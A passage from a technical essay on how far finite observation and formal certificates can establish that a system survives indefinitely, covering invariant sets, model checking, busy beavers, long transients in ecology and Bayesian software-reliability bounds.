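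### Invariant sets and Lyapunov functions

Proving that some states are safe is often enough, without finding every safe state. For the original animal, the set {4} is a viability domain because feeding at level 4 leads back to level 4. This proves that level 4 is safe but leaves level 3 undecided.

For a system that makes no choices, the corresponding certificate is an invariant set, which the system never leaves once it is inside. The two-molecule cell of McShaffrey and Beer has one that can be checked by hand. Consider the rectangle in which a lies between 10 and 14.5 and b between 4 and 4.8. Their equations give the following rates at its edges:

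- At a = 10, the cell makes at least 0.56 of a per unit of time and loses 0.50, so a rises.
- At a = 14.5, it makes at most 0.71 and loses 0.725, so a falls.
- At b = 4, it makes at least 0.225 of b and loses 0.20, so b rises.
- At b = 4.8, it makes less than 0.24 and loses 0.24, so b falls.

The motion points inward along every edge, so a cell that starts in the rectangle stays there. The largest total in the rectangle is 19.3, which is below the bursting point of 20, and both concentrations are far above the lower limit of 0.1. Four comparisons therefore prove that all these cells live forever, which a simulation of 800 time units could only suggest. Many cells outside the rectangle also survive, but the proof does not cover them.

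A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state so that the number never rises during a run. A system that starts below a given value stays below it, so the states below each value form an invariant set. The total energy of a pendulum with friction is a Lyapunov function.

Functions of this kind can also prove that something eventually happens, including many such claims that observation could not prove. Suppose a robot repairs at least one damaged part at every step and suffers no new damage meanwhile. The number of damaged parts then falls by at least one at each step until it reaches zero, so the robot always recovers. If this argument holds after every kind of damage that the model allows, it proves that the robot will keep recovering for ever, which a finite record cannot settle.

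For systems with chance, Tkachev and Abate use functions that do not rise on average. If such a function is never negative and has the value g now, the probability that it ever reaches a higher level L is at most g/L. Take an energy store with no upper limit that gains a unit with probability 2/3 and loses one with probability 1/3 at each step. Assign the value 1/2ⁿ to level n. The average value one step later is

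(2/3) · 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ + (1/3) · 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 1/2ⁿ

so it does not rise on average. Death at level 0 corresponds to the value 1, and the probability of ever dying from level n is therefore at most 1/2ⁿ. From level 10 it is less than one in a thousand. Yet a long enough series of losses could kill the system from any level, so no set of living levels is absorbing. The store escapes Tkachev and Abate's rule about absorbing sets because its levels have no upper limit.

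Checking a proposed function is often easy, but finding one may be hard. There is no general method for finding one, and a failed search proves nothing about the system.

### Bounded model checking

Engineers who verify computer chips and programs often use bounded model checking. They translate the question "can the system reach a bad state within k steps?" into a logical formula, and a solver searches for values that make the formula true. Any solution describes a run that reaches a bad state. If there is no solution, no run reaches a bad state within k steps. This result is stronger than a test of one run, but it does not rule out a bad state at step k + 1.

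A finite check can prove that a system never fails if it covers a completeness threshold, which is a number of steps such that, if no failure occurs within it, none ever will. In a finite model, each state the system can reach takes some minimum number of steps to get to. The largest of these minimums is a completeness threshold for the claim that the system never enters a bad state. The total number of states is also large enough, but checking that many steps is rarely practical, since a system with 40 on/off components can have about a trillion states. Even the smallest threshold may be large. For the robot with a store of 10,000 spare parts, a check that stops well before 10,000 days cannot reach the first breakdown. For some systems with unlimited space, such as the Game of Life on an endless grid, no method can compute a sufficient number of steps in every case.

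A method called k-induction can prove safety without such a long search. The engineer checks that the system stays safe in its first k states, and that any k safe states in a row lead to another safe state. Together, these checks prove that the system is always safe, because each new safe state extends the row by one.

The animal from before, with reliable feeding and a fixed habit, starts at level 4, feeds at levels 3 and 4, and idles below that. The second check fails with k = 1, because level 1 is a living state that leads to death, and with k = 2, because level 2 leads to 1 and then to 0. It succeeds with k = 3. No level leads to 2 under this habit, so the only rows of three living states are 3, 4, 4 and 4, 4, 4, and both lead to another 4. Looking at three states at a time excludes the path to death, which the animal never enters, because that path has only two living states.

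For some models, no k is large enough. The model may contain a loop of safe states that the system never reaches but from which a random event or a different choice would lead to failure. A sequence of states can then repeat the loop any number of times before failing. Engineers exclude these sequences by requiring all k states to be different. This makes the method complete for finite models, though k may have to be as large as the number of states allows.

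### Curves between survivors and casualties

The rectangle for the two-molecule cell is a cautious certificate because it leaves out many starting points from which the cell survives. The mortality manifold that McShaffrey and Beer calculated for the same cell traces the actual line between survival and death. The manifold is itself a run of the system, traced back from a tangent point on the boundary, and two runs of a smooth, deterministic system in continuous time can never cross. A cell that starts on one side of the manifold therefore cannot cross to the other, so this single curve shows whether the cell survives from each of infinitely many starting points.

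McShaffrey and colleagues add that this works only if the run forward from the tangent point survives for ever. If that run later leaves the region somewhere else, the curve leading back from the tangent point need not separate survivors from cells that die. There may also be several tangent points. On a smooth stretch of boundary, one must lie between any part where the motion points outward and any part where it points inward, so looking for tangent points is a systematic way to find all the dividing lines.

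Analyzing a system of several interacting cells requires further boundaries. An ordering manifold divides the starting states by which of two cells dies first. It is found by following the equations backward from the point at which both die together. When one cell dies, the survivor continues in a system with fewer variables, and its fate may depend on its state at that moment. A collapse manifold extends a dividing line from this smaller system back into the larger one, where it separates states in which both cells are still alive.

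In a system with n variables, these boundaries have n − 1 dimensions, and McShaffrey and colleagues acknowledge that they are hard to calculate or even draw when n is large. A computer also traces them with small numerical errors. A strict proof would require bounding these errors and leaving the states closest to the boundary undecided.

### From the model to the system

All these proofs are about a model, and they apply to a real system only as far as the model is right. The animal is safe at levels 3 and 4 because the model always has food for it. If the food supply were limited, it would have to be part of the state, and the kernel of the enlarged model would be empty. Similarly, if the model of the robot with 10,000 spare parts included only battery charge and wear, there could be a valid proof that the modelled robot runs for ever, but the real robot would run out of parts.

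Some certificates tolerate small errors. In the two-molecule cell, the motion along the edges of the rectangle points inward by some margin. Both molecules could form 2 percent faster or 10 percent slower than in the equations, and a cell in the rectangle would still never leave it. Someone who has measured the rates to within 1 percent can therefore rely on the proof, as long as the form of the equations is right.

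A claim that a system survives with probability 1, however, can fail if the model leaves out even a very unlikely chance event. Tkachev and Abate take any model in which survival is certain from some states and add, at every step, a small probability δ of a random jump that may land outside the region the system must stay in to survive. The probability of surviving forever drops from 1 to 0, however small δ is. For a finite horizon such as 1,000 steps, the effect is small. If δ is one in a billion, the probability of surviving that long falls by at most one in a million.

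No finite set of measurements can distinguish a probability of exactly zero from an extremely small one. Tkachev and Abate observe that if a model's probabilities come only from interpolating data, a negligible change to them can remove every absorbing set. The claim that a refuge is permanent therefore needs support beyond measurements, such as a physical law that prevents the animal's food from running out.

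The claim that a system follows a given rule at every step is itself a safety property, so observation can refute it but never prove it.

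## How long can a system look settled before it changes?

Even an observer who knows a system's rule exactly may have no certificate for it, and no better method than to run the system and wait. No general method can determine how long to wait.

No computable rule can give every program a test length such that a program still running after that many steps never stops. For any computable rule that assigns every program a test length, someone could write a program that copies out its own text, computes the test length the rule gives for that text, runs past it and then stops, so the rule would be wrong about that program. This is a form of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

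The result carries over to the Game of Life on an infinite grid. In 1982 Elwyn Berlekamp, John Conway and Richard Guy showed how to build a computer out of Life patterns, with streams of gliders as its signals, and how to make the pattern erase itself when its program stops. With a rule for how long to run any pattern before concluding that it will never die out, we could therefore work out how long to run any program before concluding that it will never stop.

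Each program has a sufficient test length. If the program stops, that length is the number of steps it takes, and if it never stops, any length will do. The theorem shows only that no single method can find a sufficient length for every program. This result depends on unlimited memory or space, since a deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat one.

### Busy beavers

The mathematician Tibor Radó turned this question into a game in 1962. A Turing machine is a simple computer with a head that moves along an endless tape of 0s and 1s. At each step it reads the symbol under the head and looks up that symbol and its current state in a table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. It halts when it reaches a blank entry in the table. Radó defined S(n) as the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts on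 a tape of 0s and eventually halts. If an n-state machine started on that tape is still running after S(n) steps, it will never halt, so S(n) steps are enough to test any machine of that size.

The first four values of S are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1983 the winner of a competition in Dortmund found a five-state machine that halts after 134,467 steps, and in 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870. Anyone who had stopped every run at 40 million steps would have listed Marxen and Buntrock's machine among those that run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration finished a proof that no five-state machine that halts runs longer than theirs, so S(5) is exactly 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof, which the program Coq has checked line by line.

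After duplicates and irrelevant variants are removed, the proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Simulation identifies the ones that halt. Simply running the others for longer can't show that they never halt, so the proof mostly uses certificates, which are invariant sets of configurations that include the starting one and no halting one. The test length of 47,176,870 steps is valid only because of these certificates.

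The test of 47 million steps is also valid only for halting. It can show whether a machine ever stops, but not whether its behaviour will later become regular. A machine nicknamed Skelet #1 never halts, but it settles into a repeating loop after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ chaotic steps. A computer running 10¹⁸ steps per second would take over 10²⁶ years to reach that loop.

Blanchard and colleagues report a six-state machine that halts after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. This number is a tower of exponents (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on), and the number of 2s in it equals the value of another such tower with 65,536 twos. S must eventually outgrow every computable function, because a computable upper limit on S would give a test length long enough to tell whether any machine halts.

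There is strong evidence that another six-state machine, Antihydra, never halts, but nobody can prove it. The machine in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, and if they do, the machine will almost certainly never halt. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance that it halts at less than one in 10 to the power 224 million. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

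The problem is often easier than these results suggest. The halting theorem rules out a method that works for every machine, but general methods decided all but 13 of the five-state machines, and individual proofs settled those 13. Of about 33 billion six-state machines, some 1,200 remained undecided when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. If someone picks a system for reasons unrelated to its difficulty, the theorem alone is little reason to expect it to be one of the hard ones, though it could be.

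### An ant and a pentomino

Langton's ant is a marker on an endless grid of black and white squares. At each step, it turns right on a white square or left on a black one, flips the square's colour and moves forward one square. Etse (2026), in *How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?*, describes its behaviour on a grid that starts all white. For about 500 steps the ant draws symmetrical figures. It then wanders with no apparent order until around step 10,000, when it suddenly starts building a diagonal "highway" by repeating a cycle of 104 moves that shifts it two squares horizontally and two vertically. *Dynamics of Langton's ant allowed to periodically go straight* (2018) puts the start of the highway at step 9,977. A test that ended after 400 steps would therefore suggest that the figures stay symmetrical, and one that ended after 9,000 that the ant never stops wandering.

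Once the highway has begun, 104 more steps are enough to prove it never ends. After those steps, the ant is back in the same local pattern, shifted, with only white squares ahead, so it must repeat the same moves. But *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that nobody can yet predict the highway from the rule without simulating the ant step by step.

Nobody has proved that Langton's ant eventually builds a highway from every starting grid with finitely many black squares, but no simulation has produced an exception. *Ants on the highway* (2024) reports that, for grids with a single black square within three squares of the ant, the disorderly phase mostly lasts between 1,000 and 100,000 steps. If the conjecture is true, anyone who waits long enough will see this phase end. Gajardo, Moreira and Goles showed in *Complexity of Langton's Ant* that the ant's path can compute any circuit of logic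 gates, and Etse notes that some questions about the path are undecidable as a result. The conjecture would be compatible with this, because the construction behind those questions uses an infinite layout of black squares.

A small change to the rule can make a system take much longer to settle. In *Dynamics of Langton's ant allowed to periodically go straight*, the ant ignores the colour every N steps and goes straight. With N = 41, it wanders for 280,085,922 steps and then builds a simple highway with a period of 82. With N = 6 or N = 50, it had not settled into any recognisable pattern after a trillion steps. Even long experience with one rule is therefore a poor guide to how long a similar rule needs.

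For other questions about the ant, detailed proofs give much shorter limits than a general argument does. The ant always leaves any finite region, and Etse asks how long that can take. The same arrangement of colours can never occur twice while the ant is inside, so it must leave a region of d squares within 2ᵈ steps. For a strip 2 squares high and 100 long, that is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. Etse follows the ant column by column and proves that it leaves a strip 2 squares high and n long within 6(n − 1) steps, and that some arrangements take exactly that long. For the same strip, this limit is 594 steps. The general limit is much larger because it counts every possible arrangement of colours, although the ant's rule lets it reach very few of them.

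A famous transient in the Game of Life starts from the R-pentomino, a pattern of five "on" squares. When Martin Gardner introduced the game in *Scientific American* in 1970, Conway had followed this pattern for 460 steps and could not say whether it would ever settle. It settles after 1,103 steps, with 116 squares on. Most of these belong to small patterns that stay still or blink, and the rest belong to six gliders moving away. These pieces no longer affect each other, so their future is easy to predict. An observer who stopped at step 1,000 would have seen a pattern that was still growing and unsettled.

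### Supertransients

Both the ant and the R-pentomino look unsettled before they settle, which might encourage an observer to keep watching. Some other systems appear to have reached their final regime when they have not.

A coupled map lattice is a row of sites that each hold a number. At every step each site applies a function f to its number and then mixes the result with those of its neighbours:

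new xⱼ = (1 − c) · f(xⱼ) + (c/2) · [f(xⱼ₋₁) + f(xⱼ₊₁)]

Here c is the strength of the coupling. In a much-studied version, f(x) = 1 − ax². *Chaotic Traveling Waves in a Coupled Map Lattice* describes a range of settings in which the row ends up in a fixed pattern or a wave that travels steadily along it. If a is below about 1.74, the time this takes grows no faster than a power of the number of sites. Above 1.74, the row first goes through a period of strong chaos whose length grows roughly exponentially with the number of sites.

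Crutchfield and Kaneko (1988), in *Are Attractors Relevant to Turbulence?*, found that sites that behave periodically on their own can produce turbulence when coupled, and that this turbulence can last for a time that grows faster than exponentially with the system's volume. They concluded that the attractor is irrelevant to what anyone observes in systems of even moderate size.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the chaos lasts 1,000 steps on average in a row of 50 sites, and twice as long for every 10 sites added. In a row of 500 sites, it would last about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ steps on average. A computer running a million steps per second would need over a thousand years to reach the end, even though this growth is only exponential.

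Statistical checks on the record would not help much. Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Long transients in ecology*, distinguish two types of these supertransients. In type I, whose length grows as a power of system size, measures of chaos decline gradually, which gives an observer some warning. In type II, whose length grows exponentially with system size, averages stay constant until the chaos ends rather abruptly. If a test stopped before then, comparing the two halves of the record would show no trend, and an observer would conclude that the chaos is permanent. According to *Deterministic and stochastic aspects of the transition to turbulence* (2014), Crutchfield and Kaneko also proposed that under certain conditions the lifetimes are memoryless, so the expected time remaining is the same after a million steps as after ten.

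It is less clear how far this applies outside such models. The same 2014 work reports Hof's finding that turbulence in a pipe remains transient, as Crutchfield and Kaneko's view would suggest. But Crutchfield and Kaneko's result is about growing systems, whereas the pipe studies concern single puffs of turbulence, which barely change in size as the flow speeds up.

Not all large systems have supertransients. *Very long transients in globally coupled maps* studies systems in which every site interacts with all the others. At some settings, their transients exceed 3,000 steps on average, but the order of magnitude stays the same as the number of sites varies almost a thousandfold. For a system like this, short tests on small copies would give a fair idea of how long to watch a large one. Measuring how transients grow over several small sizes is worthwhile before assuming that a large system's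 transients are too long to observe, though extrapolating from small sizes can fail.

### Ghosts and saddles

Ecologists have found similar behaviour in living populations. *Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2018) defines a long transient as a regime that lasts a long time without being truly stable, then gives way to another in a much shorter time. The change can happen without an outside cause. The paper traces long transients to a few mechanisms.

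One is the ghost of a vanished attractor. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, explain it with the equation

dx/dt = μ + x²

If μ is negative, there are two equilibria, one stable and one unstable. They merge as μ rises to zero, and when μ is positive there are none, so x always increases. But near x = 0 it increases very slowly, because its rate of change there is only μ. Integrating the equation gives π/√μ units of time for the whole passage from far below zero to far above it. If μ is one millionth, that is about 3,140 units. An observer who rounds x to two decimal places would record 0.00 for about 2,750 of them, and x would then go to infinity within another 200 units.

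Reducing μ by a factor of 100 makes the passage ten times longer. *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) finds numerical support for an inverse power law of this kind in a more complicated model of evolving populations.

Hastings and colleagues describe about 70 shallow lakes in the Netherlands where low water had encouraged plants to grow, which made the water clear. When the water rose again, the clear state was no longer stable. Some lakes turned murky at once, but others stayed clear for more than four years. Researchers who surveyed the lakes for only three years could easily have concluded that they had two stable states.

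Another mechanism is slow passage near a saddle, an equilibrium that attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others. A system that arrives along an attracting direction lingers near the saddle and then drifts away, imperceptibly at first. While it is close, its distance from the saddle grows in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the growth rate along the fastest repelling direction. If it passes at a distance of one millionth and λ is 0.01 per day, it takes nearly four years to reach a distance of 1. Hastings and colleagues call this a crawl-by. Predator and prey populations can go through crawl-bys repeatedly because their cycle passes close to two saddles, one with neither species and one with prey alone, whereas a system passes a ghost only once unless something puts it back.

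A long quiet period can also come from a slow variable that nobody is watching. The spruce budworm, an insect that eats fir needles, breeds much faster than the trees grow. The foliage looks constant over a few insect generations, but it is slowly changing, and eventually the insects' numbers explode. Another slow variable is the number of parts left in the store of the robot with 10,000 spares.

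Noise, time delays and spatial structure can also affect how long a system looks settled. *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026) notes that noise may shorten the transients caused by ghosts, but can also produce apparent transients by knocking a system back and forth between two states. In *Mechanisms causing the transition between spatial pattern long transients*, Xu and DeAngelis (2025) simulated competing species whose travelling waves could persist for a long time and then switch to another pattern after a minor chance event, with no change in the environment.

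Hastings and colleagues list an experiment on flour beetles, kept in jars under controlled conditions, in which the density stayed almost constant for about 70 weeks, or 15 generations, and then began to swing widely. If the experiment had ended after a year, the population would have seemed stable. The result also depended on what the experimenters counted. Morozov and colleagues mention that during the transient the number of adults oscillated while the numbers of larvae and pupae stayed constant.

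### Recognising a transient

If the equations are known, a computer can search them for likely causes of a transient. Koch and Nandan's program PyGhostID follows a model's runs and looks for places where the motion is slowest without stopping. Saddles and slow variables also slow a system down, so Koch and Nandan call a slow point a ghost only if a small change of parameters turns it into a pair of merging equilibria. In their tests, the program identified ghosts and did not flag saddles or slow variables.

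Most populations have no known equations, and Morozov and colleagues suggest recovering them from past measurements. They write each variable's rate of change as a sum of many possible terms, such as x, xy and x²z, and assume that most of the coefficients are zero. With three variables and powers up to three, each equation has 64 coefficients. If nearly all are zero, compressive sensing can estimate the rest from fairly few measurements. Running the recovered model forward can then show whether a collapse is coming.

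Ghosts are a hard case for this method. In the equation above, a tiny positive μ means the system eventually escapes, while a tiny negative μ means it has a permanent equilibrium. To tell them apart, we must estimate μ with an error smaller than its absolute value. The transient lasts longer as μ gets closer to zero, so the longest transients require the most precise estimates, but ecological records are usually short and noisy.

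Other methods use warning signs from outside the variable of interest. A species' competitors, predators or prey may begin to change while its own numbers are still constant. For a whole community, ecologists can compare the number of species with the number usual for a habitat of that size. A forest fragment with more species than usual may have an "extinction debt", meaning that some of its species are already headed for local extinction. Hastings and colleagues caution that existing methods may miss an approaching shift or raise a false alarm.

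*A model free method of predicting transient dynamics in anaerobic digestion* uses time series alone to predict the end of a transient in digesters, where microbes break down waste without oxygen. The method needs historical data or a complete control run for comparison. Operators can run a digester many times, but a self-maintaining system observed for the first time has no earlier run to use.

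## What does past survival say about future survival?

Suppose an observer knows only that a system has survived n steps. What this implies about later steps depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability that the system fails in the next step, given that it has survived so far. The simplest assumption is that the hazard rate has the same value h at every step, whatever has happened before.

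### The rule of three

A system with hazard rate h survives n steps with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is large, a long safe run would take a lot of luck, so such a run counts as evidence against large values of h. Statisticians often draw the line at luck of one in twenty, which means solving

(1 − h)ⁿ = 0.05

For small h, the left side is close to e^(−hn). Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, the solution is about 3/n. So n independent steps without a failure give a 95 percent upper bound of about 3/n on the hazard rate, a result known as the rule of three. The confidence level is 95 percent because at most about 5 percent of systems with a hazard rate above 3/n would survive all n steps. The probability that this particular system's hazard rate is below 3/n may differ from 95 percent, because it also depends on how common systems with high hazard rates are.

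After 1,000 safe steps, the upper bound on the hazard rate is 0.003 per step. A system with that rate has about one chance in ten trillion of surviving another 10,000 steps, while a system with a rate of zero is certain to survive, so the test barely narrows the range of possible survival chances over that period. The bound is more useful for short periods. Even at 0.003, the system has a 97 percent chance of surviving the next 10 steps and a 74 percent chance of surviving the next 100. To show with the same confidence that a system has at least a 95 percent chance of surviving 10,000 steps, the observer would need to see about 584,000 steps without a failure.

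Any constant positive hazard h makes eventual failure certain, because the chance of surviving n steps, (1 − h)ⁿ, tends to zero as n grows. With a hazard of one in a billion per step, the system has a 37 percent chance of lasting a billion steps and practically no chance of lasting a hundred billion. The rule of three cannot show that h is exactly zero, because its upper bound, 3/n, is always positive.

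A hazard that falls fast enough leaves a chance of surviving forever. If the hazard at step k is 1/(k + 1)², that chance is 1/2, but if the hazard is 1/(k + 1), the chance is zero. The unlimited energy store that gains units more often than it loses them has a falling hazard, because a store that has lasted a long time has usually built up a reserve. But we can't tell whether a system's hazard is falling, or how fast, if we know only that it has survived 1,000 steps.

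### What the prior contributes

To calculate the chance of surviving m more steps, a Bayesian needs a prior, which is a distribution of belief over the possible values of h before the test. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over this prior, the probability of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of surviving n + m steps is 1/(n + m + 1). The chance of surviving m more steps after n safe ones is the ratio of the two:

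(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With a uniform prior on a constant per-step hazard, the probability that a system survives m more steps after n safe ones is about one half when m = n. After 1,000 safe steps, it is 99 percent for the next 10 steps and 9 percent for the next 10,000. It tends to zero as m grows because a uniform prior gives zero probability to a hazard of exactly zero, and no number of safe steps can change that.

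Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) define perfect software as software that will never fail in a specific operating environment, and study how the probability of perfection should change the longer the software runs without failing. Suppose an observer assigns a prior probability of one half to a system being perfect, meaning that its hazard per step is exactly zero, and spreads the other half uniformly over hazards from 0 to 1. A perfect system is certain to survive n steps, and an imperfect one survives them with average probability 1/(n + 1). By Bayes' rule, the probability of perfection after n safe steps is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 1,000 safe steps raise it from one half to 0.999.

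The same 1,000 steps therefore support a probability of endless survival of zero or 0.999, depending on the prior. An observer who initially gave perfection a probability of one in a thousand would end at about one half, and one who gave it one in a million would end at about one in a thousand. The result also depends on what the observer believes about imperfect systems. Under a uniform prior, most of them have hazard rates so high that they would almost certainly fail during the test. If the observer already knows that the hazard rate is at most 0.001, and spreads the other half of the prior evenly over that range, 1,000 steps without failure raise the probability of perfection only from 0.5 to 0.61.

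Conservative Bayesian inference tries to limit this dependence. The assessor states only the parts of the prior that evidence supports, then finds the lowest chance of survival that any prior consistent with them could give. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo consider an assessor who states only the probability of perfection. If that probability is one half, then after 1,000 safe steps the worst-case chance of surviving 1,000 more is 83 percent. For 10,000 more steps it is about 60 percent, and as the future lengthens it falls towards the initial 50 percent probability of perfection. A longer test would not raise this limit, because the other half of the prior could be on a positive hazard rate too small for the test to detect.

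Salako and Muhammad (2025) prove a general form of this result in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. As the future period grows without limit, the worst-case probability of survival falls to the lowest probability of perfection that the stated beliefs and the test record allow.

They also show that weaker assumptions about the prior can require many more tests when the claim covers a limited future. Their examples concern software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. With a uniform prior on the hazard, the chance of failure on each demand, 4,602 demands without a failure justify 99 percent confidence that the next 46 will succeed. If the assessor accepts only the total probability that the uniform prior gives to each of three ranges of hazard (up to one in a million, from there to one in ten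 thousand, and anything higher), the same confidence can require as many as 46,861 demands. The prior that requires this many gives more weight to hazards low enough for the software to pass the test but high enough that it could fail during the next 46 demands.

### Systems that should almost never fail

Engineers met these limits when they began to use software in aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. An engineer testing one copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. In their example, it takes three failures to distinguish this system reliably from one that fails ten times as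 often, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Under the prior they use to represent ignorance, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a 50 percent chance of running for at least another t₀. Establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours therefore requires observing a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years.

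Littlewood and Strigini then ask what an observer must believe before a test to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours after seeing only 1,000 safe hours. In their main example, the observer gives the system a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test and a 50 percent chance after it. They conclude that the observer must have believed the claim from the start. This is a little too strong, since another prior of the same mathematical form starts at 25 percent and also ends at 50. But that prior assumes that, after the first few hours, only about a fifth of the surviving systems fail with each tenfold increase in age. The observer would need evidence for this assumption, and a 1,000-hour test provides none about later ages.

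Testing a system's parts separately does not avoid the problem, because the parts may not fail independently. Suppose a system runs three programs that vote on each output, and each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together less than once in a billion hours. But Butler and Finelli point out that shared weaknesses could raise the true rate to once in 10 million hours, and that a century of testing would probably not reveal this. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. The same concern applies to a robot with three repair arms of the same design.

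Fixing each fault as it appears also yields diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system repaired after every failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Engineers find and fix the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

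In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judge that their basic message still holds. Faster computers can now simulate far more testing, but the result depends on whether the simulation and the program that checks the answers are trustworthy. They also reject the common reading that they set a fixed numerical limit on how much an engineer can establish. That depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

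A cautious alternative is to extend the claim in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the example of the Airbus A320 series, which had made over 62 million flights. An aircraft type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification, too few to support a prediction for its whole lifetime. Combined with evidence from the design process, though, those tests might support a prediction for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six safe months would then support a claim about the next six. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose a similar approach for introducing self-driving cars.

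Dividing the future into stages means that an early failure is likely to happen while few copies of a system are in use, but it does not make the system more likely to survive. With a uniform prior, a system that has survived 1,000 steps has a 91 percent chance of surviving another 100, but only a 10 percent chance of reaching step 10,000, regardless of the number of stages in between.

A system may also have survived in surroundings different from its current ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that has completed 200 scenarios safely in a new setting. Adding 1,000 safe scenarios from an earlier, more hazardous setting raises the conservative confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. This limit depends on the assessor's prior and on how the two settings are related.

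### A stable regime that ends by chance

In many systems whose internal state changes, the hazard soon becomes almost constant, even if some states are much more dangerous than others.

Take again the animal with an energy store of 4 units that can feed only at level 3 or 4. If each attempt to feed fails with probability 0.01, a single failure rarely matters, but two in a row doom the animal. If p is the probability that an attempt fails, the average wait for two failures in a row is

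1/p + 1/p² = 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 steps

Death is certain in the long run, but about 91 percent of 1,000-step tests end without two failures in a row.

This behaviour is metastable, meaning that the system quickly settles into a regime that looks permanent, then leaves it by chance after a much longer time. A quasi-stationary distribution describes such a regime. It is a distribution over the living states that stays the same from one step to the next among the runs still alive. For this animal, it puts 99 percent of the probability on level 4, about 1 percent on level 3 and about 0.01 percent on each of levels 2 and 1. An ordinary stationary distribution can't describe the regime because it puts all the probability on death.

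Once the surviving runs follow the quasi-stationary distribution, the same fraction of them dies at every step, here about one in 10,100. The remaining lifetime is then memoryless, as it is for some supertransients, so an animal's age alone is no evidence that it has become safer.

The animal's lifetime depends strongly on details that a short test hardly reveals. If the animal could also feed at level 2, it would take three failures in a row to doom it, and the average wait for them would rise to 1,010,100 steps. Nearly all 1,000-step tests would end without a death, compared with about 91 percent before. If instead the chance of a failed attempt doubled to 0.02, the average wait for two failures in a row would drop to 2,550 steps.

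An observer who records energy levels can also count the animal's failures to feed. There will be about ten in 1,000 steps, which gives an estimate for p of about 0.01. If failures are independent, the chance of two in a row is about p², or one in 10,000. But one failure may make another more likely, perhaps because a hungry animal hunts badly. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, ten single failures without a repeat are compatible with a repeat chance of up to about 26 percent. The chance of a fatal pair starting at a given step could then be as high as 0.01 × 0.26, or about 0.003. Survival alone gives the same bound, so nearly all the improvement comes from assuming independence.

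*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, when runs may not be independent and the other evidence is weak, conservative confidence in a system can eventually fall as failure-free runs accumulate. We would also expect a long series of successes if successes and failures each come in long streaks.

### Short runs, long runs and unfinished runs

If every copy of a system has the same constant hazard, only the total number of steps matters for bounding that hazard. Ten runs of 1,000 steps then give the same bound as one run of 10,000, and they take a tenth of the time if run in parallel.

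This equivalence does not hold for systems that age. Suppose engineers watch a million copies of the robot, each with 10,000 spare parts, for 1,000 days. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per billion robot-days. Yet every copy will eventually run out of parts, and watching one copy for 30 years would have revealed this.

Butler and Finelli note that a hazard that changes with time requires even more testing, because engineers have to estimate it separately for each age. Engineers could save time by starting a test with a system already in the state it would reach at a given age, such as a robot with only 100 parts left, but they would need to know which aspects of the state change with age.

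If the engineers know how the hazard changes with age, they can adjust the calculation. Suppose the hazard rises in proportion to age and the system has survived 1,000 steps. A system at the 95 percent bound would then have about one chance in 8,000 of surviving another 1,000 steps, compared with one in 20 if the hazard were constant.

A single long run has a different weakness in that it covers only one individual. If copies differ in quality, the weak ones tend to die first, so the average hazard among the survivors falls even though no individual improves. In a large population whose constant hazards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fraction of survivors that die at step k is 1/(k + 1). A falling hazard in a batch of runs may therefore mean that individuals become more robust with age, or only that the fragile ones have died.

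Most batches also contain runs that the experimenter cut off before they failed. Statisticians call them censored, and ignoring them can cause large errors. Suppose that in 100 runs of the animal, each lasting up to 1,000 steps, nine animals die at an average age of 500. Averaging only the deaths gives a lifetime of 500 steps, and treating the cut-offs as deaths gives 955. With a constant hazard, the standard estimate divides all the steps observed by the number of deaths:

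(91 × 1,000 + 9 × 500)/9 ≈ 10,600 steps

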